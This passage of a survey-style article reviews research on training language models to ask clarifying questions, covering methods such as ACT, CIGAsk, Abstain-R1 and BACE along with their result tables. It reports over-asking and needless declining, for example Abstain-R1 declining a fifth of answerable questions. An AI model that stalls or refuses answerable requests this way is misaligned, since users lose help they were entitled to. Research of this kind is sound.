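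Unlike most of these studies, this one included a trial with people. Wu and colleagues had 201 paid participants write documents with either their model or assistants without the special training. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with their model, and participants spent 10.4% less time. That time includes reading and answering questions, which tests with simulated users usually leave out. Document writing is a favourable case, though, because the writer has many preferences that a model can't guess, and a wrong draft takes a while to read and fix. The trial doesn't show that a model's questions would save time in other cases, such as a request about football.

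### Different labels, same method

Preferences that favour questions can also be obtained without simulating future turns. Ellinger and Groh (2025), in *It Depends*, used ordinary direct preference optimization and judged each reply by itself. In their test, a conversation mentions several things, such as a helicopter, an owl and a drum, and the user then asks, "Why can it fly?" "It" could mean the helicopter or the owl, but not the drum. A good reply could ask which one the user means, cover both or say that the answer depends.

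Llama 3.1 8B usually just answered. The researchers paired 1,388 of its bad replies with better ones from other models and trained it to prefer the better ones. All the training questions were about flying. The table shows how the trained model replied to ambiguous questions about other properties, such as being sweet or able to swim, averaged over five languages.

| Reply | Before training | After training | After training, user wants simple language |
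|---|---|---|---|
| Answers outright | 92% | 4% | 17% |
| Asks for clarification | Rare | 60% | 31% |
| Hedges | Rare | 36% | 53% |

Preference training made Mistral ask fewer follow-up questions in the emotional support experiment, but in Ellinger and Groh's experiment the same method made clarification the most common reply. The difference must come largely from the preferences, since direct preference optimization strengthens whichever kind of reply they favour. The result also weakens the claim that single-turn rating necessarily discourages questions. Ellinger and Groh's labels did not depend on what the user would say next, yet they favoured questions because the researchers had decided in advance that a question was a good reply.

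The labels were biased toward clarifying questions, which counted as correct whatever they asked, while an outright answer had to cover both possibilities. After training, 96% of replies counted as correct, but only 43% of those named exactly the two things that fitted the question. The rest included vaguer questions and replies that mentioned the drum. All the requests in this test were also ambiguous, so a model that always asked a question would have scored well. The training may have taught the model to ask a question whenever a request contains a pronoun, even when the pronoun could refer to only one thing.

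*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduces ACT, a method that guards against this by including both kinds of case. Annotators had marked whether the assistant should ask or answer at each turn in a set of conversations. For each turn, ACT pairs the original human reply, which is the preferred one, with a reply written by another language model that makes the opposite choice. If the assistant should have asked, for example, the rejected reply is an answer.

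During training, the model also writes its own reply to each turn. If it wrongly chooses to ask or to answer, its reply becomes the losing example. If it chooses correctly, a simulated user continues the conversation until the model answers. The whole conversation becomes the winning example if the answer is good enough, and the losing one if it isn't. So a conversation in which the model asks at the right moment can still become the losing example if the question is useless.

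Chen and colleagues tested ACT on PACIFIC, a collection of questions about financial tables. About 16% of the questions are ambiguous, so a model that never asked for clarification would choose correctly between asking and answering about 84% of the time. Because this makes plain accuracy a poor measure, the researchers also report the average of two scores, one for asking and one for answering. A model that never asked would average about 46 out of 100.

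| Training conversations | Imitation | Ordinary preference optimization | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 69.0 | 59.4 | 82.2 |
| 100 | 82.3 | 61.3 | 86.0 |
| 250 | 86.9 | 87.7 | 89.6 |

The choice of method made a large difference with 50 conversations, but with 250, all three methods were within 3 points of each other. The labels marked which turns called for a question, and with enough of them, even a model trained by imitation learned the distinction.

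### Paying for information

A well-timed question can still be useless if it is too vague. In one example from Li and colleagues, the user asked for an "operating loss carryforward amount", but the table gave figures for both 2018 and 2019. A prompted model asked for more context, the simulated user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong total. After training, the model asked which period the user meant and got the answer right.

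Their training method, CIGAsk, rewards each question for the information it brings in. Let *y* be the correct answer and *u* the user's reply. A frozen copy of the model, which does not change during training, estimates the probability of *y* with and without that reply. The information gained is

IG = log P(*y* | conversation with *u*) − log P(*y* | conversation without *u*)

If the reply doubles the probability of the correct answer, IG is log 2, or about 0.69. The method multiplies this by 0.3, giving the question a reward of about 0.21. If the reply only repeats the request, the reward is roughly zero. When the model being trained scored its own questions, it asked for clarification on about 23% of the ambiguous requests, compared with 87% when the frozen copy did the scoring.

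The reward also depends on when the model asks. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 if it fails to ask about an ambiguous request or asks about a clear one. It gets nothing extra for answering a clear request directly. The next table compares models trained with the same method but different rewards. Every version is also rewarded for its final answer, however many turns it takes to get there.

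| Reward | Asked about ambiguous requests | Asked about clear requests | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 9% | 4% | 0.68 |
| Plus information gained | 17% | 4% | 0.74 |
| Plus bonus for when to ask | 76% | 17% | 0.74 |
| Both additions | 87% | 26% | 0.80 |

In the first row, the reward covered the whole conversation, so a question could increase it by leading to a better answer, yet the model asked about only 9% of the ambiguous requests. Rewarding more than a single turn was evidently not enough. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the model never asked in the test, although its training examples included clarifying dialogues. It probably asked too rarely during reinforcement learning for the reward to reinforce asking. The bonus for choosing correctly when to ask overcame this, but someone had to label every training request as ambiguous or clear.

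Some of the model's questions failed, mainly in two ways. Sometimes the model wrote a clarifying question, made up a plausible answer, and carried on without giving the simulated user a turn. Other times it restated the request without asking anything. Removing the bonus for when to ask roughly doubled the rate of failed questions.

A model that asks a clarifying question and then answers it has kept the turn instead of letting the user reply. Turn-taking pressure would predict this, but a simpler explanation is that the model learned partly from written dialogues, and continuing a dialogue after a question means writing the reply. Li and colleagues did not test which explanation is right. Either way, the model has to stop after it asks, and a researcher who only looked for questions in the output would count these failures as successes.

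The full method also made the model over-ask a lot. Of 1,000 requests like those in PACIFIC, about 160 would be ambiguous and 840 clear. At the rates in the last row, the model would question about 140 of the ambiguous requests and 218 of the clear ones, so about 60% of its questions would be about clear requests. But with Gemma 2 9B as the starting model, the same method produced questions about 81% of ambiguous requests and only 3% of clear ones. The original model also asked about only 6% and 9% of the items in two sets of general knowledge questions it had not trained on.

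The quality of the simulated user mattered too. When a very small model played the user during training, the trained model asked clarifying questions on only 46% of ambiguous requests. The researchers checked eight of this user's replies by hand, and only one matched what the user was supposed to want. Under the decision rule, it makes sense to ask less when replies are unlikely to help. A model trained with a poor simulated user could therefore learn to ask real people too few questions, even though they would have given better replies.

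### The price of caution

A model that learns to decline questions may also decline ones it can answer. *Abstain-R1* measures this with questions that are clear but can't be answered reliably from the information given, such as a maths problem that never defines one of its variables. The model gets 0.3 for declining such a question and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what is missing. On an answerable question, it gets 1 for a right answer and loses 1 for declining.

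The next table compares *Abstain-R1* with other versions of the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, in percentages.

| Version | Right on answerable questions | Declined answerable questions | Declined unanswerable questions | Declined and explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49 | 19 | 9 | 1 |
| Trained with no unanswerable questions | 68 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| No penalty for needless declining | 46 | 36 | 82 | 64 |
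| No supervised fine-tuning first | 53 | 13 | 65 | 9 |
| Full method | 57 | 20 | 68 | 55 |

The version trained without unanswerable questions got the most answerable questions right, but it almost never declined to answer. A developer who checked only accuracy on complete problems would choose this version. Ordinary training on checkable answers is similar to how this version was trained, since nearly all the problems can be solved. Developers therefore have a reason to produce models that always answer, even if no rater dislikes being asked questions.

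The version that skipped supervised fine-tuning learned to decline but seldom learned to explain why. A model can find a fixed phrase for declining by chance and repeat it, but a correct explanation is different for every question. The original model gave one only about 1% of the time, so reinforcement learning had few correct explanations to reward.

The full method was about 10 points less accurate on answerable questions than the version that nearly always answered. Whether that is worth it depends on how often users leave something out and how much harm a wrong answer does. These results carry over only partly to ambiguous requests, where the model can ask and then answer, because an unnecessary question delays the answer rather than ending the attempt as declining does.

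### Knowing when to stop

Khebour and Krishnaswamy also trained their shop assistant. The first version imitated an ideal questioner that knew which item the customer meant and always chose the most useful question. It asked about every ambiguous request and never about a clear one. The distinction was easy to learn because a clear request came with a list of one item, and even 150 training examples were nearly enough to learn it.

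Requests that needed several questions were harder. Three reinforcement learning methods started from the imitating model. GRPO compares several complete conversations about the same request and makes everything in the better ones more likely. ArCHer trains a second model to estimate the value of each reply. BACE, the researchers' own method, uses the imitating model to draft one question and one answer on each turn, and trains only a small component that picks between them. The table shows how often each version asked exactly as many questions as the ideal questioner before answering.

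| Questions needed | Imitation | GRPO | ArCHer | BACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 98% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Two | 89% | 70% | 65% | 85% |
| Three or more | 67% | 35% | 34% | 83% |

GRPO and ArCHer made the assistant worse at longer exchanges, and most of ArCHer's errors came from answering when it should have asked one more question. The methods probably had trouble crediting the right question. GRPO gives every turn in a conversation the same credit, so a useful question counts as much as a pointless one in the same conversation. Only about one training request in ten needed more than one question, so the assistant had few chances to learn that a second question was useful. Single-turn rating can't be responsible, because the reward covered the whole conversation and the simulated customer always replied correctly. The GRPO averages are rough, since one of its five training runs accounts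 for much of the drop.

BACE avoided this problem by separating the decision to ask from the writing of the question. Over 99% of its decisions followed the rule of asking as long as more than one item was still possible. That rule suits the scoring, because a guess between two items is worth 0 on average and a question that settles the matter leads to 0.9. It would work poorly for a chat model, because almost any request has a second possible reading and the model isn't given a list of the possible readings.

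More questions don't always help, even when a lot of information is missing. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write clarifying questions about software bugs before a separate agent tried to fix them. The rewards favoured specific questions that asked for something new and important and that the person reporting the bug could answer. GPT-5 played that person.

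| Who wrote the questions | Average number of questions | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| Trained model | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Trained model, no reward for answerable questions | 2.5 | 24.4% |
| Nobody, but the report was complete | 0 | 41.6% |

The trained model did as well as GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. The difference in bugs fixed was only three out of 250, too small to show that the trained model was better. Its advantage was in choosing what to ask, as about a quarter of its questions were about the error itself, such as the exact message, compared with a tenth of GPT-5's.

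Removing the reward for answerable questions eliminated nearly all the benefit. Someone who reports a bug can usually supply an error message but can't describe the internal state of the program. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that questions the user can't answer do harm by filling the conversation with useless material. The full method still wasted effort, because the simulated user could answer only 37% of its questions.

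### Rules that developers write

Developers also set written rules about asking. OpenAI's first Model Spec, a public document from 2024 on how its models should behave, advised models in a live conversation to ask instead of guessing when a request was significantly unclear. It advised models running without a live user to answer by default. In 2025, Anthropic set a higher bar for asking by instructing Claude to try answering first.

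Rules like these can correct a general tendency to ask too much or too little, but the model still has to judge how unclear a request is. Prompted models judged this badly in the shop and with the financial tables. A product's design can make the judgment matter less, as the two-column layout of Google's health assistant did.
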